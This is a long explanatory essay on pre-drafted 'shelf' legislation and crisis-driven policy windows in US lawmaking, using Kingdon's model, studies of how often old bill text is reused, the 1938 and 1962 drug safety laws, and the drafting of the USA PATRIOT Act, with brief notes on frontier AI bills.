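# Pre-drafted bills and crisis windows in US lawmaking, from the drug acts to frontier AI

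## Why laws passed after a shock are often drafted before it

Shelf legislation is a bill, or part of one, that somebody drafts before a crisis and that Congress can take up when the crisis comes. A disaster, an attack or a corporate collapse may hold Congress's attention for some weeks, but a complex statute takes months or years to write, so a Congress that wants to act within weeks has to work largely from existing text. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, did not respond to a sudden emergency. The president signed it more than fourteen months after that Congress opened, even though one party controlled both chambers and the White House.

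Much of a drafter's time goes into choices that fill only a few lines. In a bill on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, the drafter must first define which models the law covers. Most bills do this with a training-compute threshold, under which duties begin once the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model passes a set total. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold for one of its reporting duties at 10^26 operations, and several state bills adopted the same number. Developers can estimate their compute before training ends, which makes the test easy to apply. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and better training methods let newer models match older ones with less compute. So the drafter must also decide who may change the threshold later, and how.

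Drafters must also deal with preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict, but Congress can decide how much state law a statute displaces. It can override every state rule on the subject, override only the rules weaker than the federal one and leave states free to go further (floor preemption), or say nothing and let the courts resolve conflicts. Companies that want a single national rule and states that want to keep their own laws will fight over the wording, and they can rarely settle it within weeks.

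### How a bill moves, and where it stops

A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, sometimes after releasing a discussion draft for comment. The bill goes to the committee that handles its subject. If the chair favors it, the committee holds hearings and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the floor. In the House, a simple majority can pass it.

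The Senate floor is harder to get through. According to *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman 2024), a bill needs either unanimous consent, which any senator can block with a "hold", or a slow procedure that ends in a vote to close debate, called cloture. Cloture takes 60 of the 100 senators. Budget reconciliation bills are exempt from the 60-vote requirement, but Senate rules limit them to spending and revenue. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

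A bill dies if it has not completed these steps by the end of a two-year Congress. Its sponsor then has to reintroduce it and start over. For bills in the 119th Congress, that date is January 3, 2027.

Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical Congress, and about 300 become law, according to *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, a LegBranch article by the political scientists Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson. Volden and Wiseman tracked the Senate's own bills after they cleared or bypassed committee, about 550 in each Congress.

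| Fate of Senate bills with action beyond committee (Volden and Wiseman) | 115th Congress (2017–2019) | 116th (2019–2021) | 117th (2021–2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law alone | 24% | 21% | 29% |
| Became law inside another bill | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| Passed the Senate, did not become law | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Died in the Senate | 49% | 44% | 37% |

The second row shows that the number of these Senate bills that became law inside a larger package rose from 36 to 102 over three Congresses. Most of these packages are must-pass bills, which Congress cannot easily let fail, such as the yearly defense authorization or an omnibus spending bill. House bills fare worse in the Senate, where more than half die in committee without a hearing. A draft that cannot pass by itself therefore usually needs either a crisis that changes the votes or a larger bill that is going to pass anyway.

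### Kingdon's three streams

In 1972 Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed the garbage-can model for organizations with unclear goals, where people drift in and out of decisions. Their main example was universities. In the model, problems and remedies pile up side by side, as if in a bin, and a decision is made when a problem and a remedy happen to come up together. Most people instead picture policymaking as a sequence in which somebody finds a problem, experts compare remedies and officials pick the best. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) returns to the 1972 image of solutions in search of issues, in which people have a favorite remedy first and then wait for a problem to attach it to.

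John Kingdon, also a political scientist, applied the idea to the federal government in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Drawing on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, he described three largely independent streams of activity.

The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to think need action, because a statistic worsens, a program disappoints or something terrible happens. In the policy stream, committee staff, agency officials, academics and interest groups work on proposals, whether or not anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, shifts in the national mood and pressure from organized interests.

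The policy stream is the slow one. Kingdon compared it to a "primeval soup" in which ideas float about, collide and combine. Their backers spend years on what he called softening up: they give speeches, publish papers, testify at hearings and introduce bills that they know will fail, until the specialists and some members of Congress have grown used to the idea and the worst objections have changed its shape. Many ideas die in the soup. Kingdon found that the survivors tend to pass certain tests:

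- the proposal is technically feasible;
- it fits the values of the specialists in the field;
- its cost is tolerable;
- the public will probably put up with it;
- elected officials are likely to be receptive.

Technical feasibility is a modest requirement. In *Technical Feasibility*, Hudson describes it as whether something can be done with resources that exist or are easy to create, and warns that vested interests will call almost any proposal unworkable. Kingdon's tests apply to ideas, and a bill meant to pass within weeks must also meet further tests of readiness.

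A policy window is the short period in which a recognized problem, an available proposal and political will coincide. Some windows open on schedule, with a new administration or an expiring program, and others open without warning. According to a summary of Kingdon at Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, a window can close because people believe the problem has been dealt with or decide that no action will follow, because the crisis passes, because a key official leaves, or because no single alternative emerges. Because of that last cause, having several rival bills ready may be less useful than having one.

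In Kingdon's account, somebody has to join the streams while the window is open, and he called that person a policy entrepreneur. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, quote his definition, "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas", and treat these advocates as indispensable to the model. Entrepreneurs invest time and reputation in a proposal long before it has a chance of passing, as Elizabeth Warren did with the consumer bureau that Congress created in 2010. Cairney (2017) argues in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that once attention has turned to a problem it is too late to start producing a solution, so successful entrepreneurs have one ready.

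### Which shocks open a window

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to cover crises and disasters but also a symbol that catches on or something that happens to a policymaker personally. *After Disaster* (Thomas Birkland, 1997) narrowed the concept enough to study it across earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on an identifiable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at practically the same time. Birkland (2018) explicitly argued that Kingdon's version was too broad.

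The condition about timing matters politically because officials who hear of a failure first can prepare an explanation and a modest fix. When everyone hears at once, groups outside government can offer their own explanation and remedy before an official account is established. Harm that builds up slowly doesn't give them this opening, however large it is.

*After Disaster* examines why only some disasters change the agenda. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, stresses that these events work differently across policy fields and over time. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a law-review article on seven major financial laws from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the CARES Act of 2020, argues that it is nearly impossible to predict which events will bring a legislative response. The triggers it identifies include close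 elections and a bank megamerger as well as financial crises.

That article also disputes how much of an entrepreneur's draft survives, arguing mainly against the law professor Roberta Romano. Her "iron law of financial regulation" holds that Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, with little information about what has happened, and that entrepreneurs use the moment to promote ready-made proposals with little regard for whether they fit. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* finds that entrepreneurs rarely get their ideas enacted "off-the-rack" and have to rework them, sometimes heavily, to hold together a coalition that may break up during the debate. Both accounts give people with prior proposals a central role, but they differ over how much the proposals change before enactment, which the text of bills can partly settle.

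### How much of a new law is old text

The most careful attempt to measure this is Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp's *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2014), which the *American Journal of Political Science* published in 2015. The researchers divided every version of the 111th Congress's 11,081 bills (2009–2010) into 119,704 distinct sections and searched for passages that the Affordable Care Act shared with earlier bills.

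Wilkerson and colleagues used a method from genetics that finds similar stretches in two strands of DNA. The program starts from a run of ten words shared by two sections and works outward, character by character. Each matching character adds 2 points, each mismatch subtracts 1, and a gap subtracts 5 when it opens and half a point for each character it continues. They counted a pair only if it scored above 1,046 points, so two sections had to share at least 523 matching characters, or roughly ninety words. They also required language that grants or changes legal authority ("shall", "may", "must", "is amended") and filtered out boilerplate such as routine reporting duties.

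Of the act's 432 substantive sections, 312 (72 percent) matched a section of an earlier bill. The matches came from 204 bills (the paper's closing discussion gives 232), only four of which became law on their own. One source bill, introduced in the Senate in June 2009, would have required employers to give nursing mothers break time and a private place. It never left committee, but its language is in the act, slightly rearranged. Many of the source bills came from Republicans, all of whom voted against the final law.

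The 72 percent figure overstates how much of the act was drafted in advance, for two reasons. First, the four largest sources were the health reform bills that congressional committees were writing during the same months, so many matches are between successive versions of the same work. Only 124 sections, 29 percent, matched text published before what the paper treats as the first of those committee bills. Second, some matches are false. In the first validation test, about a third of the passages that the program flagged as shared ideas were not, and these were mostly boilerplate. The team retrained the filter but still listed false positives as a concern.

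The search also missed earlier sources, because it began in January 2009. For example, according to the paper, the Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy insurance had appeared in Republican bills in 1993. Shared wording also doesn't prove that one bill caused another. For laws passed after a shock, the figure for the Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the financial crisis of 2008, may be more telling. It had 266 shared ideas, more than any other law of that Congress except the Affordable Care Act.

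In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) searched two decades of lawmaking for "hitchhikers", whole bills that became law inside other bills. About half of all the bills that became law did so this way, according to their LegBranch article, and more Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own. Counting hitchhikers doubled the number of members who had at least one bill become law, and many of the additional members were in the minority party. The true share of hitchhikers is probably higher, since the study left out bills from earlier Congresses and bills that Congress enacted only in part. Using 30 years of data, Volden, Wiseman and colleagues find in *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own.

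Reuse is ordinary, but the evidence suggests that the reused text usually hasn't waited a decade. In *The (Sometimes Untraceable) Origins of Policy Ideas in Congress*, Gelman traced each idea in seven landmark laws back to its first appearance in a bill. Congress had put the laws together in very different ways, but ideas that had lingered had usually done so for only a few years. "Most ideas are pretty new," he told an interviewer in Roll Call's *Where do ‘untraceable’ laws come from* (2025), explaining that members sense that something is going to happen and write for it. About 15 percent of the sections matched no bill introduced since 1993, because leaders had added them at the end, behind closed doors.

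Even that 15 percent may not be newly written. These studies compare bills only with other bills, so they cannot detect text taken from a draft that an agency or interest group wrote but no member had introduced. State legislators clearly borrow from outside groups. LSE's *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* argues that legislators with little time and few experts turn to such groups for legal language, and it tests the argument on state laws about abortion insurance and self-defense. The American Civil Liberties Union reports that AI bills, too, often copy other bills or model bills with small changes. Using text comparison, ACLU (2026) found bills close to a model from the software company Workday and to another from a civil rights group.

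### The drafts and crises that nobody counts

Nearly all of this research begins with laws that passed. Burstein, Froese and Bauldry (2005), in *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, complained that scholars concentrated on enacted bills and on important or controversial issues, and knew relatively little about proposals that never get near a final vote. This is a serious gap for the study of shelf legislation, because it leaves out drafts that were ready when no crisis came and crises that opened a window in which nothing passed. Scholars who study Kingdon's model think most windows close before anyone can use them.

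Showing that early drafting helps bills pass requires comparing the laws passed after a shock with the bills that failed. Suppose nine in ten of the laws contain text written before the shock, and so do nine in ten of the failed bills. Then the old text made no difference to whether Congress acted. It may still have shaped the content of the laws, which is a smaller claim with much better support. The history of any one law that followed a disaster, such as the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, can establish only the smaller claim by itself.

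The few studies that follow failed ideas offer little encouragement to anyone who plans to write a bill and wait. *The Legislative Recycling Bin*, which covers House bills from 1979 to 2015, finds that reintroduced bills are less likely to succeed than others, perhaps because the bills that keep coming back are the weak ones. Still, Gelman tracked bills that everyone knew would fail and found that a number of their ideas later became law. Ideas seem to depend on their sponsors to stay available in the meantime. *The Deaths of Ideas in Congress* (Gelman 2024) finds that ideas vanish more often when their sponsors leave Congress, but finds no similar pattern when a policy window closes.

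## The drug safety laws of 1938 and 1962

Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician and former city health commissioner, kept a food and drug bill before Congress from June 1933 to June 1938. A generation later, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee spent almost three years on hearings and a bill to lower medicine prices. Each bill was in trouble when news broke that a drug had killed or maimed people, and each became law within a year of that news. Copeland's bill became the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, with a safety rule missing from the original draft. Kefauver's became the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, without the patent and price measures he had fought for.

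### A bill that had waited since 1933

The law Copeland wanted to replace dated from 1906. It let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then part of the Department of Agriculture, act against drugs that were mislabeled or fell short of their stated strength. The agency could not stop the sale of a drug because it was dangerous.

Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, got President Franklin Roosevelt's approval to seek a new law in early 1933. FDA officials, department lawyers and three outside advisers began drafting in late March and had a complete bill by June. The chairmen of the House and Senate agriculture committees declined to introduce it. Senator Royal Copeland introduced it unchanged on June 12, 1933, and later admitted that he hadn't read all of it. The most detailed firsthand history of the Act is *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (Cavers, 1939), by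 a law professor who was one of the advisers and who calls himself a biased judge.

The drafters had met with food and drug companies in April but did not show them any text, because they wanted a bill introduced before the session ended. Cavers came to think this was a mistake, because some of the changes that industry later forced could have been made quietly in 1933, and the secrecy created suspicion that never fully went away.

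A law against using public money to influence Congress kept the FDA from lobbying for the bill. Its officials instead put together an exhibition of products they could not remove from sale, and a reporter named it the Chamber of Horrors. According to *Part II*, the 1938 chapter of the FDA's own history, the exhibits included an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman, a tonic containing radium, and Banbar, a worthless "cure" for diabetes. The exhibition was what Kingdon calls softening up, and it went on for years before the disaster.

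Several groups opposed parts of the bill. Patent-medicine makers disliked that the FDA could seize a suspect product in many places at once. In 1935 their Senate allies won an amendment, by 44 votes to 29, that in most cases limited the agency to one seizure of a mislabeled product at a time. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead and arsenic, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on poison residues. The hardest dispute was over false advertising, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already policed and did not want to share with the FDA. The Senate passed a version of the bill in 1935 and the House passed another in June 1936, but the House then rejected a last-minute compromise on advertising by 190 votes to 70, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. The Senate passed the next version in March 1937, but the House had still not voted on it that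 autumn, when people began to die from a new medicine.

### What Congress added after the Elixir deaths

Sulfanilamide was a new and effective drug against streptococcal infections, and the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, wanted to sell it as a liquid. The company dissolved it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and called the product Elixir Sulfanilamide. A company pharmacist checked its appearance, flavor and fragrance. According to Cavers, animal tests or a look at the published literature would have revealed the danger.

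Sources differ on the number of deaths. Cavers, writing soon afterwards, gives at least 73 and perhaps more than 90. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 71 adults and 34 children, which matches the total of 105 in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, a medical history. The FDA's *Milestones US Food and Drug Law History* gives 107. Inspectors recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons that the company had shipped, but their only legal ground was that a product called an "elixir" had to contain alcohol and this one did not.

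Copeland introduced a separate, short bill on new drugs in the special session at the end of 1937. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky wrote a fuller version, and the House committee put Chapman's text, with minor changes, into the food and drug bill already before it. The text became section 505 of the enacted statute (U.S. Congress, 1938). Before selling a new drug, a company had to file an application with its safety studies, a list of ingredients, a description of its manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the secretary of agriculture refused it after offering a hearing or postponed the date to as late as 180 days after filing. Copeland's own bill would have required the seller to hold a positive finding from the secretary, whereas section 505 allowed a drug to go on sale if the secretary took no action.

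Even so, the law now required something close to a license for new drugs, which was a larger change than the drafters of 1933 had attempted. They had been told to improve a system that caught offenders after the fact, and they did not propose licensing. In 1939 Cavers still believed that Congress would not have accepted a general licensing system, and he doubted that the science was good enough to run one.

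Cavers compares the successive bills clause by clause. His comparison, read with the text of the Act, shows where its main parts came from.

| Provision | In the 1933 bill? | What happened to it by 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Action against drugs that are dangerous when used as labeled | Yes | Kept, in narrower wording |
| Directions for use on drug labels | Yes | Kept, with warnings made compulsory |
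| Warning on habit-forming drugs | Yes | Kept, but the secretary lost the power to add unrelated drugs to the list |
| Rules for cosmetics | Yes | Kept, except for soap |
| Limits on unavoidable poisons in food | Yes | Kept with little change |
| Several official quality grades for one food | Yes | Cut to a single standard in 1934 |
| FDA control of advertising | Yes | Dropped |
| Safety application before a new drug is sold | No | Added after the Elixir deaths |

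The ban on dangerous drugs, which had been in the bill since 1933, would have given the FDA a proper ground for seizing the Elixir. But it would have applied only after the product went on sale, and Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed the original bill. Only the last row of the table deals with the period before sale. Congress also made the new-drug rule effective immediately, while most of the Act took effect a year later.

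### Whether the deaths passed the bill

According to the FDA, the public outcry reshaped the drug provisions and "propelled the bill itself through Congress". The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) also says a drug crisis pushed the bill into law, though it credits women's groups with defending the consumer provisions. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), an article on the 1938 Act, says scholars commonly hold that new regulatory statutes follow tragedies and scandals.

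Cavers makes the narrower claim that the deaths were "directly responsible" for the new-drug provision. He writes that there was seldom reason during the five years to doubt that some law would pass. He also saw little sign that the public was aroused. By his count, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the Act passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill.

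The timetable gives Cavers some support. A dispute over advertising had killed the bill in 1936, and in March 1938 Congress settled it with a separate law, the Wheeler-Lea Act, which left food and drug advertising with the FTC. This removed the largest obstacle three months before the final vote, for reasons that had little to do with the Elixir. The deaths did not end the other disputes either. In the House, apple growers won a court-review clause so sweeping that Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace said he would rather keep the 1906 law, and the two chambers had to soften the clause in conference. Roosevelt signed the Act on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the deaths. The deaths clearly changed what the Act contained, but it is harder to show that they were the reason it passed in 1938.

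*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that the poisonings pushed Congress into hastily requiring animal tests, which it describes as poor predictors of harm in humans. The Senate did pass Copeland's short bill without debate. But section 505, as enacted in 1938, didn't mention animals. It required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", which left the choice of method to the government and the company. Congress first mentioned animal tests in that section in 1962.

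### Kefauver's price bill and thalidomide

According to an earlier version of the FDA's history, 1938 was neither the first nor the last time that a public health bill reached a president only after a drug disaster. The next major case began as an inquiry into prices, when Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes an earlier report on antibiotics that had covered much of the same ground. In 1956 three manufacturers made 47.4 percent of all antibiotics, and between a third and a half of the price went to marketing. Prices hardly changed, and the report suggested that companies might be using some patents in ways that conflicted with antitrust law.

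Kefauver's bill, S. 1552, would have made drug companies prove that their products worked. It would also have limited drug patents through compulsory licensing, which obliges a patent holder to let competitors make the product for a fee. In June 1962 officials from the Kennedy administration and the drug industry presented a substitute that left out the patent provisions. Kefauver protested, the administration withdrew its support, and the bill seemed to have no chance of passing.

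In July, newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Australia. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer reviewing the American application, had kept the drug off the market, but the American company had given it to about 1,200 doctors for trial use. The FDA linked the drug to 17 deformed infants born in the United States, and President Kennedy warned Americans that they might have it at home. Kefauver and the administration now both accepted the reduced bill, with additions that the FDA had drafted to prevent another thalidomide. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on October 10, less than three months after the news broke.

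The best-known part of the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, the law's formal title, let the government refuse a drug that lacked "substantial evidence" of its effect. Congress defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. This requirement had little to do with the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and the 1938 safety rule had largely held. Kefauver's bill had already included proof of effectiveness, and the disaster got it passed.

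Other sections of the 1962 law addressed the thalidomide disaster more directly. The 1938 Act had exempted drugs meant only for research. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on neglected drugs, explains that companies could send such drugs freely to qualified investigators if they labeled them as experimental. Thalidomide had reached American patients through this exemption. The new law let the government require laboratory and animal results before human trials began. It could also require signed agreements from the doctors and records of the outcome. Doctors had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent, unless they judged this unfeasible or against the patient's interests. Congress also ended the automatic clearance of drugs when the government's review time ran out. The government now had 180 days to either approve an application or offer the company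 a hearing. State drug laws stayed in force unless they directly conflicted with the amendments.

The statute contains very little of the price program. The only section on patents requires the health secretary to answer questions from the Patent Office and do research for it on request. Another section widens the government's power to inspect drug factories but bars inspectors from demanding financial or pricing data, the kind of information Kefauver had built his hearings on. The rules on official drug names are probably the closest thing to a remnant of the program, since a common name on the label makes it easier to compare a costly brand with a cheaper equivalent.

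The patent measures had already been dropped from the substitute bill in June, a month before the news, so the crisis did not cause their removal. The outcry persuaded Kefauver to accept a bill he had denounced, but it did not enable him to restore the patent provisions, presumably because the public was afraid of unsafe drugs, and compulsory licensing would not have made any drug safer. Anyone with a pre-drafted bill faces the same risk, because a crisis adds votes for the parts that seem to address it, while the other parts still need a majority of their own.

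### The agency behind both laws

The case that a disaster changed when the law passed is much stronger for 1962 than for 1938, because a bill that looked dead in June 1962 was law by October. Pharmacy historians treat the link between thalidomide and the 1962 law as settled. Higby (2017), in *Remembering Pharmacy's Past*, says it is well known that Congress acted in response to thalidomide, then describes the earlier hearings on drug prices as context.

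Some scholars think the focus on disasters hides the role of the FDA, which was already prepared to use them. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder 2023) warns that attention to a single drug, even one as harmful as thalidomide, can obscure the institutional history that began before it and continued through the reform. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of political scientist Daniel Carpenter's FDA history *Reputation and Power*, credits Carpenter with documenting how agency officials exploited opportunities to extend their influence. The record of the two laws fits this view. FDA staff supplied most of the ideas in the 1933 draft, advised Copeland on amendments for five years, and wrote the thalidomide provisions in 1962.

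Tugwell's drafters had asked for control of drug advertising in 1933, but Congress gave the FTC powers over it in 1938. The 1962 law partly reversed that decision by moving authority over prescription drug advertising from the FTC to the FDA, on the matters that the FDA's new rules would cover.

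## The surveillance powers behind the USA PATRIOT Act, 1995 to 2001

On September 13, 2001, two days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Senate voted to let investigators trace e-mail much as they already traced telephone calls. Senators had received the text half an hour before the debate, which lasted about half an hour. The FBI had wanted this power since the Clinton administration, and Congress made it part of the USA PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed on October 26. Only part of the Act was drafted before the attacks, though people sometimes describe all of it that way. Several of its powers had appeared in earlier bills, but Justice Department lawyers wrote others in the week after the attacks, and Congress rewrote or added more in October.

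### Proposals from before the attacks

Three sets of rules limited electronic surveillance before 2001. Under the criminal wiretap law of 1968, investigators could listen to calls only with a judge's order, based on probable cause, and only for crimes on a fixed list. Orders were easier to get for pen registers and trap-and-trace devices, which record who contacts whom but not what they say. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) set up a secret court that could authorize surveillance of foreign powers and their agents without proof of a crime. O'Harrow recounts in *No Place to Hide* that Congress passed FISA after investigations in the 1970s found that the FBI, the CIA and the Army had spied on political activists.

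President Clinton asked for wider powers in 1995, after a bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people. Civil libertarians on the left and right, including Representative Bob Barr of Georgia, got most of the surveillance measures removed before Congress passed the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act in 1996. Two of the removed measures became law in weaker form in 1998. In 2000, some members of Congress proposed more powers against computer crime, and others worked on money laundering. O'Harrow writes that many of the proposals senators revived after the September 11 attacks originally had nothing to do with terrorism.

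| Power | Earlier proposal | Why it was not law by September 2001 | Section of the 2001 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps for more terrorism offenses | Clinton administration request, 1995 | Dropped from the 1996 act | 201 |
| Giving wiretap evidence to intelligence agencies | Comparable language before 2001 | The Justice Department objected | 203(b) |
| Delayed notice of a search | Anti-methamphetamine bill, 1999–2000 | Removed after privacy objections | 213 |
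| Pen registers in FISA cases on a showing of relevance | Clinton administration request, 1995 | Dropped in 1996, passed in 1998 with a stricter test | 214 |
| Business records in FISA cases | Clinton administration request, 1995 | Dropped in 1996, passed in 1998 for hotels, car rental firms and a few others | 215 |
| Tracing e-mail, with orders valid nationwide | Bill by Senators Schumer and Kyl, 2000 | Died in committee amid privacy objections | 216 |
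| "Special measures" against foreign banks and countries involved in money laundering | House bill by Representative Leach, 2000 | Cleared committee but got no floor vote | 311 |
| Checks on foreign banks' US accounts, and a ban on accounts for shell banks | Senate bill by Senator Levin, August 2001 | Introduced about five weeks before the attacks | 312, 313 |
| Broader computer-hacking offenses | Senate bills, 2000 | The two chambers did not agree in time | 814 |

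The money-laundering bills best fit the description of shelf legislation. Members of Congress had already written them in full, and a House committee had examined and approved the 2000 bill. The main obstacle had been opposition from Phil Gramm, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He lost the chair in June 2001, when the Democrats took control of the Senate, so he was less able to block such a bill even before the attacks. Title III of the Act, which requires banks to know more about their foreign customers, drew on both bills.

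The row on wiretap evidence is an exception to the usual story that Congress had frustrated investigators. The Congressional Research Service's section-by-section history, *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*, reports that the Justice Department had earlier objected to language much like section 203(b), arguing in part that officials could already share the information in the more serious cases. After the attacks, the department asked for a much broader version.

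### Six weeks from draft to signature

| Date in 2001 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 13 | The Senate adds the Combating Terrorism Act to a spending bill |
| September 19 | The Justice Department and Senator Patrick Leahy exchange drafts |
| September 24 | The House Judiciary Committee holds a hearing on the Justice Department's draft |
| September 25 | Attorney General John Ashcroft testifies to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
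| October 3 | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on civil liberties; the House Judiciary Committee approves its own bill, 36–0 |
| October 4 | Senate leaders introduce S. 1510 |
| October 11 | The Senate passes S. 1510, 96–1 |
| October 12 | The House passes a different version, 337–79 |
| October 17 | The House passes a money-laundering bill, 412–1; anthrax closes the House |
| October 24 | The House passes the final bill, 357–66 |
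| October 25 | The Senate passes it, 98–1 |
| October 26 | President Bush signs it |

The September 13 amendment came closest to enacting an old text in full. According to the section-by-section review in Wong (2005), *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I*, most of it called for reports and reviews, on subjects such as the readiness of the National Guard and the control of dangerous pathogens. Only three sections widened surveillance, and they covered pen registers, wiretaps for terrorism offenses and wiretaps for computer fraud. Wong writes that nearly half of the provisions had already passed the Senate, but his evidence is a floor remark by Senator Jon Kyl, who said only that "some" came from a bill passed a year and a half before. Kyl's counterterrorism bill had passed in November 2000, ten months before the amendment. So the Senate had probably approved much of the uncontroversial text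 before, while the disputed powers came from proposals that had stalled.

The Justice Department had no finished bill ready after the attacks, so it drafted one, mostly from old ideas. On September 12 Viet Dinh, the assistant attorney general for legal policy, gathered about half a dozen lawyers and advisers and asked them, "What are the problems?" According to O'Harrow, they spent the next days listing limits on their work, some of which FBI and Justice Department staff had complained about for years. They did not know whether the law let them trace e-mail. They needed a wiretap order to get voice mail from a telephone company, but only a search warrant to get the tape from a suspect's answering machine. After several nights they had a forty-page draft.

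Leahy, the Vermont Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, brought a 165-page draft to the meeting on September 19. His staff had worked separately from Dinh's, yet both drafts updated the pen-register law for the Internet, strengthened the money-laundering laws and made FISA wiretaps easier to get. The overlap suggests that specialists on both sides already knew the same proposals, much as committee staff and agency officials do in Kingdon's policy stream.

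The bill moved quickly partly because its ideas were old and partly because Congress skipped some of the usual steps. Leahy had offered to negotiate directly with the White House to save time, and the full Senate Judiciary Committee never took up the bill, according to WNYC Studios, a public radio producer that interviewed him. On October 1 he told the majority leader that he had a deal. Ashcroft rejected it the next morning, then complained to reporters about the "rather slow pace" of the legislation. The Senate allowed four hours of debate on October 11. Senator Russell Feingold of Wisconsin offered three amendments, lost all of them, and cast the only vote against the bill.

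The House Judiciary Committee had approved its bill unanimously, with votes from members who rarely agreed, but the full House never voted on that text. At the committee's hearing *Anti-Terrorism Investigations and the Fourth Amendment After September 11, 2001* (2003), Representative Jerrold Nadler of New York complained that the Justice Department and House leaders had drafted a replacement in secret. He said members had about an hour to read several hundred pages, and most relied on summaries when they voted.

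The two chambers then skipped a formal conference. The administration feared that the members who would lead one might endanger the bill, according to Wong, who relies on "Seven Weeks", a history of the talks later written by Beryl Howell, Leahy's adviser in them. Leaders settled the differences in House Speaker Dennis Hastert's office the week a letter containing anthrax reached the Senate.

### What the negotiations changed

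The Association of College & Research Libraries, whose members worried about requests for library records, said in its *Washington Hotline* that the final law was "only modestly changed" from Ashcroft's proposal. Wong goes further and calls the Act entirely the administration's creation, although he also writes that Ashcroft did not draft all of the new measures from scratch. A Congressional Research Service comparison of the Justice Department's draft with the enacted text supports neither description. It covers a large part of Title II, which contains the surveillance powers.

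Five sections of the act passed almost exactly as the Justice Department had written them. Section 209 lets investigators seize voice mail with an ordinary search warrant, and section 220 lets a court issue a warrant for electronic records held anywhere in the country. Section 206 authorizes "roving" FISA orders, which follow a suspect who keeps changing telephones and don't have to name each company that must help. Criminal investigators had been able to get roving wiretaps since 1986, so the department was copying an existing power into FISA. Section 212 covers emergency disclosures by Internet and telephone companies, and section 204 covers a technical exception for foreign intelligence.

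Congress narrowed several of the other requests:

- The department wanted FISA orders against foreign agents to last a year. Section 207 allows 120 days at first, with extensions of up to a year for people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents.
- It asked to share wiretap evidence with any federal employee. Section 203 limits this to foreign intelligence information and to officials in fields such as law enforcement, intelligence and defense.
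- It asked for power to monitor hackers with the consent of the computer's owner. Section 217 excludes people who have a contract to use the system, so an Internet company cannot invite the FBI to monitor its own subscribers.

Section 215, on business records, changed the most and was the most disputed section of the Act. It grew out of a 1995 request and a 1998 law, whose procedure the department said it had used fewer than five times. The department's September draft would have replaced that procedure with a subpoena that the attorney general could issue without a judge. The House Judiciary Committee's October compromise kept the FISA court in the process but gave the department much of the scope it wanted. An order could now cover "any tangible things" held by any business or person, and the FBI no longer had to give specific facts suggesting that the records belonged to a foreign agent.

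Congress greatly narrowed two other requests. The department had asked for the power to detain indefinitely any noncitizen whom the attorney general had reason to believe might further terrorism. The final Act required him to bring charges or begin deportation within seven days. The department had also asked to use FISA whenever foreign intelligence was "a" purpose of an investigation. Congress wrote "a significant purpose" in section 218. This was still a large change, because officials had previously read the law as requiring intelligence to be the primary purpose.

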